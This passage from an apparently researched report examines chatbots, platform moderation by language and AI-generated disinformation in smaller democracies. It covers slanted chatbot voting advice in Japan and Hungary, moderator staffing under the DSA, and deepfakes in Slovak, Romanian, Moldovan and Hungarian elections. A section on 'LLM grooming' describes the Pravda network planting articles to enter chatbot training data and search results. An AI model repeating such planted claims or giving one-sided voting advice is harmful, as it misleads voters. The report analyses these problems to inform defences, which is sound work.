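|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban corporate donations | 34 | 85 | 88 | 98 | 100 |
| Keep the pacifist constitution | 54 | 66 | 37 | 97 | 98 |
| Don't raise defence spending | 58 | 66 | 70 | 74 | 87 |
| Cooperate with China | <1 | 60 | 42 | 0 | 1 |
| Cut the consumption tax | 5 | -7 | 6 | -2 | 0 |

When voters expressed no view, no model recommended the Communists more than 7.3% of the time. Three models recommended the LDP in 41 to 50% of these cases, and the other two usually declined to recommend a party.

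Other parties also matched these views. On every issue where the Communists took a left-leaning position, at least one other party, most often the Social Democrats, took the same one. The Communists had said in a newspaper survey that they favoured neither a tougher nor a friendlier policy on China, yet two models recommended them to many voters who wanted cooperation.

Miyazaki and Hall blame the sources that models can access. Major Japanese newspapers try to block AI crawlers, while the Communist Party runs an open website with its own daily paper, *Akahata*. Several models cited the party's site more than almost any other source. *Akahata* also looks like an ordinary newspaper, and in a separate test some models labelled party pages as news media. On this account, a model searching for independent reporting could retrieve campaign material and treat it as news.

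The study's own results weaken this explanation. The newspapers' barriers evidently didn't block every model, since both versions of Grok cited mainly national newspapers. Yet both versions produced some of the largest swings towards the Communists.

Miyazaki and Hall also repeated the experiment after the election without web search. The pattern weakened substantially in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash but not in GPT-4o Mini or Grok. In a test of newer models, left-leaning views raised GPT-5.4's recommendations of the Communists by 56 points with search and 60 without. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 43 and 42.

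*Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor*, a summary from APARC, a Stanford research centre, goes too far in attributing the results to the sources that models can access. Live search seems to matter for some models but hardly at all for others. *Akahata*'s open archive may have influenced those others through their training text, but nobody has tested that.

Asking the model to name only one party probably exaggerated the slant. If a model rates three parties almost equally, a slight preference can lead it to pick the same one nearly every time. A voter who asked for a comparison might get a much more balanced answer.

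Refusing to answer can also favour one side. GPT-5 Mini declined to choose a party for about 38% of the voters who wanted fewer foreign workers, compared with 20% of voters overall.

Japanese is a high-resource language and Japan is a large country, so the study doesn't show that small languages cause slant. It does show that models from different companies can all lean the same way in one country, so a voter who checks a second chatbot may get the same advice. Miyazaki and Hall didn't test whether anyone would follow the advice. They cite a 2025 study by Velez, Green and Sevi, which found that chatbot voting advice informed young voters without a party but seldom swayed them.

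### The missing opposition party in Hungary

*Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), an audit by the civil liberties group Liberties, tested the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini in Hungarian about three weeks before Hungary's April 2026 election. Researchers gave each chatbot the exact positions of one party, without naming it, and asked for voting advice.

When given a profile with the positions of Fidesz, the governing party, Gemini picked Fidesz every time and ChatGPT did so half the time. When the profile had the positions of Tisza, the main challenger, Gemini picked Tisza 10% of the time and ChatGPT never did. For the Tisza profile, ChatGPT presented the Democratic Coalition, a small party unlikely to enter parliament, as the closest match in half of its answers and mentioned Tisza in only 20%. All of these ChatGPT answers also discussed parties that weren't running.

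Outdated information explains this better than a slant towards the government does. ChatGPT recommended other opposition parties to Tisza's supporters, including one that had dropped out of the race. A model that had learned mostly from coverage of earlier elections would make the same mistake. The Japanese study offers some support for this explanation, because models there also under-recommended two newer parties, Sanseito and Team Mirai, that went on to do well.

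If so, a factual error can slant a chatbot's answers even when the model has no preference, and it will usually hurt new parties. This may be a bigger problem in small languages, which have fewer recent articles to correct what a model learned earlier. The Hungarian audit can't test this because it had no English version and made only ten attempts for each profile with each chatbot, and Liberties itself calls the findings indicative.

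The chatbots also gave Hungarians false precision. When researchers asked how closely their views matched each party, ChatGPT put one party at 25 to 35% in one answer and 60 to 70% in another answer to the same request.

The language a voter uses can affect a chatbot's political slant, even when the voter doesn't ask for voting advice. *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025) found that the Chinese model DeepSeek preferred Western leaders overall but rated China's leader Xi Jinping more favourably than other models did, especially in simplified Chinese. A bilingual voter could therefore get a different assessment of the same politician by switching languages.

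### Articles written for machines

Some people try to influence chatbots' answers by publishing material for AI systems to find. The best-known suspect is the Pravda network, mentioned earlier for its Irish-language site. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which introduces an open model for European languages, a French government agency exposed the network in 2024 as a group of more than 190 pro-Russian websites. The network published over 3.6 million articles that year, apparently more to get them into AI training text than to attract human readers. Researchers call this tactic LLM grooming.

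A planted article can affect a chatbot through training or through search, which need different defences. TildeOpen's developers excluded the network's sites from their training text in every language, but a chatbot built on the model could still find those sites in a live search. The articles can also spread through other websites. *SWARM* (2026), a dataset of Russian propaganda in search results, refers to a 2025 report that Wikipedia pages, language models and posts on X had all cited the network.

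Estimates of how much of this material gets through vary widely. *TildeOpen LLM* cites an audit in which ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false narratives in about a third of their answers. But *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), another ISD study, found only two links to the network in 300 answers about the war in Ukraine.

The two results conflict less than they seem to because the first audit looked for false stories that the network had spread, while ISD asked about broad subjects such as refugees and peace talks, which have plenty of good reporting. A chatbot can also repeat a story without linking to the network if it finds a copy elsewhere. ChatGPT, for example, cited a little-known Azerbaijani site's repost of an article from RT, a Russian state broadcaster.

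ISD's wider results suggest that the wording of a question matters more than its language. Maristany de las Casas asked four chatbots 15 questions in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. About 18% of the answers cited a source with ties to the Russian state. The share was 11% for neutral questions and 24% for questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. It varied much less by language, at 20% in both Spanish and Italian and 15% in both French and German.

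One reason may be that chatbots can answer in one language using sources in another. The Russian sources in the Spanish and Italian answers were mostly in English, and ChatGPT cited the reposted RT article, also in English, in answers to Italian, Spanish and German questions. So a propagandist may not need to publish in a voter's language. Chatbots can also use an English fact-check to answer a question in Latvian, if someone has written one.

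Critics of the grooming theory argue that planted claims appear in chatbots' answers mainly when no better sources are available. A recent American case supports them. On 20 October 2026, a fake video accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of misconduct. Researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation. Jessica Brandt, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, reports that Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI summaries were repeating the accusation the next morning, before any authoritative rebuttal had appeared. She adds that the operation may have benefited from the chatbots without targeting them.

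That happened in English, in one of the most closely watched races in the country. In a small language, a false claim might go unrebutted for longer, and one about a minor local subject might never be rebutted. The Pravda network would then have an advantage, because it can publish claims faster than journalists can check them.

None of these audits measured how often planted claims reach answers in a language as small as Irish or Latvian. A chatbot answering in Irish may well rely on English pages and never retrieve the network's Irish site. A useful test would ask, in both Irish and English, about false claims the network has published in both languages, and record which pages the chatbot used. It would need to include claims that nobody has debunked, because testing only popular, already debunked ones would make chatbots look safer than they are.

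## How much moderation and fact-checking does each language get?

In the second half of 2025, Facebook and Instagram shared one moderator who spoke Maltese, two who spoke Latvian and three who spoke Estonian, too few to keep watch through a weekend. Widely spoken languages can be short of moderators too. On X, Spanish and Arabic had only about 7% as many moderators per post as English. Most platforms publish such figures only for the EU's official languages, so voters elsewhere usually can't find out who, if anyone, reads posts in their language.

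### How a post reaches a moderator

Moderation on a large platform starts with software. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes three kinds:

- Rate limits restrict how quickly an account can act, which hampers bots.
- Matching tools find exact or near copies of text, links, images, audio and video that Meta has already judged to break its rules.
- AI classifiers estimate how likely it is that new content breaks a rule.

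Rate limits and the matching of copied images and videos work the same in every language. Text classifiers depend much more on language. Based on the classifier's estimate, the software leaves a post alone, shows it to fewer people, removes it or sends it to a human reviewer.

Meta ranks posts for reviewers by severity, likelihood of a violation and how fast they are reaching a large audience. This could put small countries at a disadvantage. A video with 200,000 viewers may have reached a tenth of the electorate in a country with 2 million voters, but that audience is ordinary in the United States. Unless Meta adjusts for the size of the country, the video will wait behind American ones.

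A shortage of reviewers matters more for some types of content than for others. In the first half of 2025, automation accounted for 99% of the spam that Facebook removed in the EU, but only 49% of hateful conduct, 15% of bullying and 11% of violence and incitement. People still handled most of the removals that depended on what the words meant. Facebook also closed 106 million accounts under its account integrity rules, which cover fake accounts, and automation handled 97% of them. Automation can therefore catch a clumsy network of bots in any language without anyone reading its posts.

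### What do platforms have to report by language?

The DSA requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report their moderation staff "broken down by each applicable official language of the Member States", according to DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023). They must also report how accurate their automated moderation is in each language. Russian isn't an official EU language, so the rule doesn't require platforms to report how many moderators they have for Russian-speaking voters in Latvia.

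Platforms used to choose their own format for reporting on content moderation. A common template took effect in July 2025, and the first reports using it were due in late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026).

The template has helped only partly. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) checked the first reports from eight platforms. Only Facebook and Instagram gave accuracy figures for all 24 official EU languages. LinkedIn covered 22 and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave figures by neither language nor country. Figures by country can't show whether a platform moderates Latvian posts less accurately than Russian posts in Latvia.

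The EU also runs a public database with a record for each moderation decision. The eight platforms sent it 630 million records for the second half of 2025. Counting how many Estonian posts a platform removed would require knowing the language of each post, but platforms don't have to report it. *Automated Transparency* (2024) found that the only large platforms that did were Google Shopping, Google Play and Booking.com. Outsiders can see roughly how many people a platform employs for a language, but not how much work they do. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, points out that the missing language data make moderation in smaller countries hard to assess.

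### Moderators per post

A raw count of moderators says little, because some languages have far more posts to check than others. Tonneau and colleagues (2025), in *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms*, made the first comparison that takes this into account. It covers YouTube, Meta, TikTok, X, Snapchat and LinkedIn, and it works like this:

1. Take the number of moderators for each language from DSA reports published between summer 2023 and autumn 2024, and average them. An EU language that a platform doesn't list counts as zero.
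2. Estimate how much content there is in each language. For X, the team used 375 million posts, and for YouTube a random sample of about 26,000 videos. Software identified the languages, and native speakers' labels served to correct its errors.
3. Divide moderators by content, then divide the result by the same figure for English.

Suppose a language has 10 moderators for a million posts and English has 100 for two million. The language has 10 moderators per million posts, compared with 50 for English, so it gets 20% of English's allocation. The team could make this comparison only for X and YouTube. The YouTube results are rough for the smallest languages, because a language that accounts for one video in 2,000 would appear only about 13 times in the sample.

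YouTube, Meta and TikTok had at least some moderators for nearly every official EU language. X, LinkedIn and Snapchat had large gaps in coverage, mostly in southern, eastern and northern Europe. About 16 million X users in the EU, or 14% of its users there, had no moderator for their national language. The Media Leader's *Social platforms’ 'language blind spots' in content moderation bring brand safety concerns* gives the equivalent figures as 8 million (16%) for LinkedIn and 7 million (7%) for Snapchat.

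X's older-format *DSA Transparency Report* for one April-to-September period lists 1,275 moderators, of whom 1,117 had English as their main working language. Even counting second languages, X listed nobody for Czech, Danish, Dutch, Estonian, Finnish, Hungarian, Lithuanian, Maltese, Romanian, Slovak, Slovenian or Swedish. It listed one person each for Latvian and Irish. A language's size therefore doesn't predict whether X covers it, since Dutch and Romanian each have more than ten times as many speakers as Latvian.

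The figure of 16 million users somewhat overstates the problem. In the countries concerned, the languages X doesn't cover made up only 31% of posts on average, and some of the rest must have been in English or another language it does cover. But a campaign aimed at local voters would probably use the local language.

Among languages that have moderators, some of the worst ratios of moderators to content are in very widely spoken ones. On X, Portuguese had 9% of English's allocation, and Spanish and Arabic had 7% each. On YouTube, the three averaged 55% of English's level, while most other European languages had more moderators per video than English. Spanish and Portuguese probably do badly because so much of their content comes from Latin America, where the DSA doesn't apply.

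X had 27 moderators for every million daily posts in English. That figure is useful here only for comparison with other languages, because nobody outside the company knows whether 27 is enough.

### Why one moderator can look like plenty

Italian and Bulgarian had similar numbers of moderators on X, although there were 78 times as many posts in Italian. According to The Media Leader, a single moderator was responsible for about 92,000 Bulgarian posts a day. At a similar staffing level, a single Italian moderator would be responsible for about 7.2 million.

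Tonneau and colleagues found that Bulgarian and German were the only languages on X with more moderators per post than English. A single Bulgarian moderator would give a rate of only 11 per million, compared with 27 for English. They probably used an average above one, perhaps because X listed more Bulgarian-speaking moderators in some of its reports.

Either way, Bulgarian looks well staffed only because it has so few posts. A week has 168 hours and a full-time job covers about 40 of them, so constant cover needs at least four or five people, not allowing for holidays. If posts arrived evenly through the week, a lone moderator would be off duty for about three-quarters of them. A moderator who works Monday to Friday would miss the last weekend of a campaign, including election day if the vote is on a Sunday.

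A lone moderator also has to handle everything from fraud to threats, with no colleague to ask whether a joke about a politician was really a threat. If strong political views affect that person's decisions, nobody else on the team can read the posts and notice. These problems come from the small size of the language community and remain even when the ratio looks good. Italian has the opposite problem, because several platforms could hire enough Italian speakers to cover the night and still leave most posts unread.

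### The counts since the new template

The Danish government's research centre on social media, Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, used the harmonised reports to compare moderator staffing in the second half of 2025. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026) found that none of the eight platforms compared had moderators for all 24 official EU languages. Facebook and Instagram had covered all of them in the centre's 2024 analysis. The table shows Meta's moderator counts for both platforms and the share of automated removals on Facebook that Meta later reversed, which is an indicator of error.

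| Language | Meta's moderators, July–December 2025 | Automated removals later reversed, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2,961 | 20.6% |
| Portuguese | 1,923 | 16.5% |
| Danish | 25 | 16.2% |
| Estonian | 3 | 6.4% |
| Latvian | 2 | 10.2% |
| Maltese | 1 | 24.7% |

Latvia and Denmark are both smaller democracies. Denmark has about three times as many people but more than twelve times as many Meta moderators for its language, so population alone doesn't explain the difference. Advertising revenue might, since companies earn more from users in richer countries, but nobody has tested this for Latvian and Danish.

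These counts are less reliable than they look. Meta revised its count of Danish-speaking moderators for late 2023 from 6 to 25 after the centre had published its first analysis, so a small language's count can change fourfold through a correction alone. Trujillo and colleagues add that a moderator who speaks two languages can be counted twice, and that some of Meta's Spanish and Portuguese speakers handle content from outside the EU. YouTube listed 6,024 moderators without a language, who may well review images and other content that needs no reading.

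Other platforms have different numbers of moderators for the same languages. Euronews (2024) reported that TikTok had six Estonian moderators in the first half of 2024 and none for Maltese or Irish. A compilation by INACH, a network of organisations against online hate, includes a platform that had 22 moderators for Latvian and 33 for Slovak around the start of 2025, enough to cover nights and weekends.

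Staffing for Danish also varies widely by platform. *Ugennemsigtige rapporter peger på huller i techgiganters indholdsmoderation* (2026), a shorter brief from Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, lists 56 Danish speakers at Snapchat, 25 at Meta, 24 at YouTube, 11 at TikTok and none at X, LinkedIn or Pinterest. Snapchat had added 41 since 2023, while TikTok had dropped from 27 to 11. Snapchat's staffing does little for voters who follow politics on X, and an influence operation would presumably choose a platform with few or no Danish speakers.

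### Wrong removals and missed posts

The reversal rates in the table don't follow the number of moderators. The rate was lower in Slovak (9.8%) and Irish (6.3%) than in English (10.7%), and Maltese had the highest of all 24 languages. Meta calls the measure only a rough guide, because some restored posts weren't removed by mistake and some mistaken removals are never reversed.

In a small language, a low error rate could be a bad sign, because most wrong removals come to light only if someone complains and a reviewer can read the complaint. If an Irish speaker gives up, or a reviewer who can't follow Irish upholds the removal, the error is never counted. The high Maltese rate may mean that the software is bad at Maltese, or that the one reviewer who reads Maltese is good at correcting the software's mistakes.

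For persuasion, harmful posts that stay up matter more than harmless posts that are removed. Platforms must now report recall, which is the share of rule-breaking content that their automated systems catch. Facebook reported an overall recall of 0.52 and Instagram 0.73, though both claimed an accuracy of 1.00. Accuracy can be high when recall is low because most posts are harmless. Suppose a million posts include 100 that break the rules. A system that catches 52 of them and wrongly removes two harmless posts makes only 50 mistakes, so its accuracy rounds to 1.00 even though it misses 48 of the 100 harmful posts.

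YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015 for users' videos and 0.9996 for advertisements. The gap is so large that YouTube probably measured the two in different ways. Ranking platforms by recall would be unwise until they agree on how to measure it.

A small test in the Baltic states suggests that user reports can't easily make up for what the software misses. The Latvian think tank Providus reported 21 pieces of content, including disinformation, hate speech and incitement to violence. According to BECID's *Digital Services Act Fails to Protect Baltic Users from Harmful Content*, the platforms' only action on the reports was one removal on Facebook, which the user wasn't told about. Facebook and TikTok sent automated replies saying they had found no violation, and YouTube had done nothing after a month. Platforms reacted when the authorities contacted them. The test had no English or German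 comparison, so it can't show that Baltic users are treated worse than others.

### Tamil, Kiswahili, Quechua and Maghrebi Arabic

Outside the EU, most of the evidence comes from interviews. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Content Moderation in the Global South* is an 18-month study of Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua, based on interviews with users, digital rights advocates, language activists and people at technology companies. Interviews can show how moderation goes wrong, but not how often.

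The four cases differ in ways that a count of moderators does not measure. Maghrebi Arabic is a group of North African dialects that many Arabic speakers from further east struggle to understand. An "Arabic" moderator may therefore be of little use for a Tunisian post, and the 7% figure for Arabic on X probably overstates the service Tunisians get. Quechua has little digital text, and most countries where people speak it conduct national politics mainly in Spanish. People speak Kiswahili in several countries, so a moderator who knows the language may not know each country's political parties.

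Tamil is spoken mostly in India and Sri Lanka, and only Sri Lanka, with about 17 million voters, counts as a smaller democracy in this report. For a study of Tamil content moderation, researchers surveyed 147 frequent social media users in the two countries and interviewed 17 people, including moderators and trust and safety staff. Tech Policy Press' account of the study, *Lost in Translation*, lists users' ways of getting around moderation first among the findings. It also describes democratic backsliding in both countries. If a platform there mistakes criticism of the government for abuse, the critics lose a channel that may be hard to replace.

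Translation is one cause of wrongful removal. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* tested this by asking people whether posts in Mandarin and in English translation broke Facebook's rules. English-speaking reviewers judged the harmfulness of the translated posts differently from native speakers reading the originals, which can lead a platform to remove harmless posts and keep harmful ones. Mandarin already has a great deal of training text, so better data alone may not solve the problem if the reviewer doesn't know how people use the words.

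*Think Outside the Data (2025)* makes a broader version of this argument: more data wouldn't be enough, because developers designed the usual methods around English, and those methods work poorly for languages that have complex word forms or are often mixed with others. It also blames companies for investing little in less profitable markets. *Inequalities and Content Moderation*, which focuses on Africa, likewise finds too few moderators and too little AI support in markets that platforms regard as marginal. If these papers are right, a small, poor country is held back by both unsuitable language technology and low investment from companies, and better technology would fix only the first problem.

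### Could AI moderation narrow the gap?

Platforms are already replacing people with software. TikTok's moderation staff for the EU fell 41%, from 6,354 reported in October 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026, according to Social Media Today. In that half-year TikTok removed about 104 million uploads, 94.1% of them without human review.

AI moderation could help speakers of small languages. In the translation tests described earlier, the best models preserved meaning about as well in Maltese as in German. Such a model can read Maltese posts at any hour, and adding Maltese to a system that already handles German costs little. English speakers would gain less because they already have thousands of moderators, and it is easier for AI to improve on a small human team than a large one.

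The results so far are mixed. In the tests with false articles, the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 flagged far fewer requests in Igbo than in English, but more in Urdu. A platform that relied on it would protect Urdu speakers better than Igbo speakers. Moderation, like refusal, also depends on local facts that a model may not have.

AI moderation still needs people. Meta trains its tools on reviewers' decisions and has reviewers check each new tool against current content before switching it on. A platform that dismisses its last Estonian speakers can no longer tell when its Estonian filter stops working. Checking takes far fewer people than moderating. If one person can label 200 posts a day, a test set of 1,000 takes a working week. The case for AI moderation therefore seems strong, but only if the platform keeps a few native speakers to test it.

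Platforms may not spend the savings on better moderation, and even one whose software reads Latvian perfectly can still decide to leave a post up. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would cut back automated moderation worldwide, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, acknowledged that more harmful content would appear as a result. The Danish organisation Digitalt Ansvar found that Meta's moderation on Instagram in the EU shrank by 74% during that year.

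### Can platforms spot synthetic content in every language?

Some methods of detecting synthetic content don't depend on language. A hidden mark that an image generator puts in its files is the same in every country, and matching tools can find copies of a fake recording once a platform has identified it. Detectors that judge the writing are more likely to vary by language. Free detectors caught the Apertus developers' trial propaganda, but so would a detector that flagged everything in the languages they used, which would be useless on a real platform.

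DSA data can't show how well platforms detect AI fakes in each language. The database lets platforms label an item as synthetic media, but Trujillo and colleagues found that X used this label for almost all of its 218,000 or so records, while TikTok used it for none of its 169 million, so neither platform's labels give a sensible count of AI fakes. Tech Policy Press' *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA* found surprisingly little new material on generative AI in the platforms' separate risk reports, with the exception of Google's. A national election authority that wants to know how well a platform detects cloned voices in Slovak would have to test it with Slovak recordings.

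### Who checks the claims?

Moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules, and many political falsehoods don't. If a post falsely claims that there is a plan to cut pensions, a moderator may have no reason to act, and the response depends on fact-checking by journalists who can find out that no such plan exists.

When a fact-checker rates a Facebook post false, Facebook demotes it, showing it to fewer people. In the first half of 2025, Facebook demoted almost 9 million pieces of content in the EU this way. Automated systems made 78% of these demotions, presumably by finding copies of claims that fact-checkers had already rated. Users complained about 208,000 of the demotions, and Facebook lifted about 9,300, or one for every 22 complaints. For ordinary removals, it restored one post for every three complaints. Fact-checked demotions therefore seem to hold up fairly well when users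 challenge them, although the two kinds of complaint may not be comparable.

This system favours large languages. Investigating a false claim takes about as long in Estonian as in German, but the German fact-check can reach far more people and suppress far more copies of the claim. Each fact-check therefore costs more per voter in a small country, even if wages are lower. Translation can help when a claim comes from abroad, because a fact-checker in Tallinn can build on work from Berlin, but there is no foreign fact-check to translate for a rumour about a local mayor.

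A country's fact-checkers don't necessarily cover all its languages, as the Pravda network's Irish-language site showed. Baltic fact-checkers have to divide their time between the national language and Russian.

Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking programme, starting in the United States. The 9 million demotions show that the programme was still running in the EU during the following months. Ending it there would probably hurt small languages most, because their fact-checkers have fewer other sources of money and readers. Meta's American replacement follows X's model, in which volunteers write notes on misleading posts and a note appears only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Notes in a language with few volunteers may not get enough ratings in time.

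TikTok's *Report March 2026* (2026) lists by country the ads it removed for misinformation in the second half of 2025, including 656 in Germany, 21 in Latvia, 11 in Slovakia and 10 in Estonia. The Estonian ads had 620 views in total and the Slovak ones 588. The 21 Latvian ads had about 128,000, which was 11% of all views of such ads in the EU, although Latvia has less than half a percent of the EU's population. The number of ads removed therefore shows little about how many voters saw them first. One or two ads could account for most of the Latvian views, so the figures don't prove that TikTok is slower to remove ads in Latvian.

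## What happened in recent elections in smaller European democracies?

Nobody has shown that AI-generated content changed the result of an election in Slovakia, Romania, Moldova, Hungary, Latvia or Ireland. Some fakes reached hundreds of thousands of viewers, usually with help from local politicians or parties. Romania's annulled election is the best known of the six cases, but hardly any of the evidence about it concerns AI-generated content.

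The evidence for claims about what caused these results varies a lot in strength. Here, a claim is "measured" if somebody collected data on the effect itself, for instance by comparing voters who saw a fake with similar voters who didn't. It is "inferred" if it rests on indirect evidence, such as polls or view counts, and "asserted" if nobody has offered evidence for the causal link.

### Slovakia, 2023: a fake recording two days before the vote

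On 28 September 2023, Slovaks began sharing a fabricated recording in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, appeared to discuss rigging the coming election with the journalist Monika Tódová. Two days later, Šimečka's party lost to Smer, whose leader, Robert Fico, had promised to end military aid to Ukraine.

Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, reconstructed the first day:

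- After 10:00, somebody created the video file.
- At 12:05, Štefan Harabin, a pro-Russian former justice minister, forwarded it to his Telegram channel, where it got about 13,000 views.
- Around 15:00, Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on two Facebook accounts.
- At 15:45, fact-checkers at the news agency AFP started work on it.
- Around 16:00, the police published a warning about AI fakes.
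- Shortly before 22:00, AFP published its fact-check, and Facebook flagged the video the same day.

This was a fairly quick response for a small language, but Marček's posts and the video on Telegram were still up in November. AFP's Robert Barca counted more than 100,000 views, about half of them through Marček, and another 30,000 for a single Instagram post.

The recording has been traced only as far as a private Telegram account whose posts Harabin had often forwarded, and its maker remains unknown. On the same day, Russia's foreign intelligence service accused the United States of trying to fix the election for Progressive Slovakia. The head of the Slovak interior ministry's centre for hybrid threats saw similarities between the accusation and the recording but couldn't prove a connection.

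The fake was crude, with poor audio played over a still picture of the two supposed speakers, and Barca pointed to the unnatural intonation. But subtitles gave every word, so viewers could follow the story even if the voices didn't convince them. Voice cloning can evidently serve some purposes even when it handles Slovak badly.

### Did the recording decide the Slovak election?

Two sources assert, but do not demonstrate, that the fake affected the election. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) stated without qualification that it had swung the result. Afifi, in *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, also gives it a key role in mobilising disenchanted voters, but calls the analysis speculative because data were lacking.

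De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, dispute this account. The claim that the fake was decisive rested partly on exit polls that had put Šimečka ahead. They reply that distrustful Fico supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters, which would have hidden some of his support. A simpler objection is that exit polls ask people how they have just voted, so they would already include any votes that the recording changed two days earlier. A gap between the exit polls and the result therefore can't be evidence of the recording's influence.

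De Nadal and Jančárik also describe a country that was already receptive to Fico's message. Pro-Kremlin websites had been active since at least 2010, only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government, and over half believed disinformation about election manipulation. De Nadal and Jančárik recognise that a distrustful public is also more likely to believe a recording about fraud. But many of the people who believed it had probably already decided against Šimečka.

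Smer won about 148,000 more votes than Progressive Slovakia. To account for that margin, the recording would have had to switch about 74,000 voters from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, since each switch changes the gap by two votes. It had roughly 140,000 counted views, many of them presumably from followers of Harabin and Marček who would never have voted for Šimečka. If the recording only persuaded his supporters to stay home, it would have had to persuade about 148,000 of them, which is more than the number of counted views.

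Those counts leave out chain emails, TikTok and YouTube, so the evidence isn't conclusive, but it makes it unlikely that the recording decided which party came first. The recording could still have changed some votes, and nobody has measured how many.

### Romania, 2024: mostly accounts and payments

Romania has about 18 million registered voters, the most of the six countries. On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had declared no campaign spending, unexpectedly won the first round of the presidential election with about 23% of the vote. On 6 December, two days before the planned runoff, the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

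The main public evidence comes from intelligence documents that Romania's president declassified on 4 December. They describe about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote, including nearly 800 that were created in 2016 and had hardly posted before. They also report that one TikTok user gave about $381,000 to accounts that promoted Georgescu. Paid influencers described the qualities of an ideal president without naming anyone, and commenters then named Georgescu.

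The court's ruling mentions non-transparent use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence", but the declassified documents are about coordinated accounts, influencers and undeclared money, none of which requires AI. Pasting a candidate's name under thousands of videos takes little knowledge of Romanian, and the influencers, who did need good Romanian, were Romanians.

A foreign state may not have paid for all of it. In December 2024 the Romanian investigative site Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, a mainstream party with its own candidate, had funded one of the influencer campaigns. The party denied promoting Georgescu.

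Romanian authorities complained that TikTok hadn't marked Georgescu's videos as election material, which TikTok disputed. The European Commission opened proceedings against the company in December 2024. The most drastic response was the Constitutional Court's decision to annul the election, which came only after people had voted in the first round.

Georgescu had single-digit support in polls a few weeks earlier, so many of his voters must have turned to him late. TikTok probably helped, but the polls can't separate the effect of paid promotion from that of the videos' own appeal or anger at the established parties. The court didn't estimate how many votes the campaign had changed. In January 2025, the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned that courts shouldn't annul elections solely on the basis of classified intelligence, and noted that the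 effect of online campaigning is hard to prove.

### Moldova, 2024 and 2025: paid people who used AI

Moldova has about 3 million registered voters, and influence operations there use both Romanian and Russian. On 20 October 2024, Moldovans voted in the first round of a presidential election and in a referendum on writing the goal of EU membership into the constitution. The referendum passed by about 10,500 votes.

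In a country as small as Moldova, an operation that shifts very few voters can matter. But the best-documented method was paying for votes, which doesn't require persuading voters with AI. According to Moldovan police, a network run by Ilan Shor, a fugitive businessman living in Moscow, sent about $39 million to more than 130,000 Moldovans in September and October 2024.

In Moldova, an AI-generated fake video that spread around the local elections in late 2023 showed President Maia Sandu endorsing a Russia-friendly party and announcing that she would resign. Sandu won a second term in November 2024, and no study has measured whether this or other AI fakes cost her votes.

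The clearest account of AI use in an influence operation comes from an undercover BBC reporter who joined a network before Moldova's parliamentary election of 28 September 2025. The network, which was linked to Ilan Shor, offered people monthly payments to post against the pro-European government. Its organisers taught recruits to write posts with ChatGPT but warned them that too much AI would make the posts feel less natural. The BBC found at least 90 TikTok accounts in the network, with more than 23 million views since January.

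This is close to the mix of local people and AI that Schroeder and colleagues expected. The operators apparently thought that AI text alone wouldn't be convincing. The view count is large for a country of about 2.4 million people, but it includes repeat views, probably some views from abroad, and views of videos that people made without AI.

Sandu's party won about 50% of the vote and kept its majority, so the operation failed to bring down the government. Its posts may still have persuaded some voters.

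### Hungary, 2026: the governing party's own videos

In Hungary, most of the synthetic content came from the side already in power. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, had governed for 16 years and turned the country into what Political Capital's *Why state-sponsored disinformation can fail*, a study by a Hungarian research institute, calls an increasingly hybrid regime. Before the election of 12 April 2026, Fidesz and its allies published AI videos in Hungarian on a scale that none of the other five cases matches:

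- In one, a girl waits for her father to come home from a war, and his captors then execute him. Two Fidesz Facebook pages got 714,000 and 842,000 views for it.
- In another, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, telephones the opposition leader Péter Magyar and orders him, in Hungarian, to send money to Ukraine. Orbán's post of such a video had over 1.5 million views, according to the OECD's *Hungarian PM Posts AI-Generated Deepfake Video, Prompting EU Warning* (2026).
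- Fidesz's campaign director posted a realistic video in which Magyar described a pension policy that he had never proposed.
- A TikTok account ran six fake news reports, with an AI presenter, about Magyar's supposed anger problems. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates the reliability of news sites, counted 385,000 views by mid-March.

The makers were Hungarians with a party's resources, so the language gave voters no protection.

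Foreign operations did worse. *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026), a European Digital Media Observatory brief that draws on the Hungarian fact-checking site Lakmusz, describes three smear stories linked to the Russian group Storm-1516. Two of them reached around 100,000 Facebook users through advertisements, but none got into the mainstream media. Another network, Matryoshka, posted videos about Hungary on X only in English, and they didn't catch on among Hungarians, though they may not have been meant to. Suspicious email accounts also sent many of the posts to Lakmusz, perhaps in the hope that a debunking would spread them further.

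Meta stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU in October 2025, but enforced the ban badly. One Fidesz ally, the National Resistance Movement, spent at least 24 million forints (about €62,000) on political ads in the following month. According to EDMO, Meta usually stopped such ads, but often only after hundreds of thousands or even millions of people had seen them, and the advertiser could then place the same ad again.

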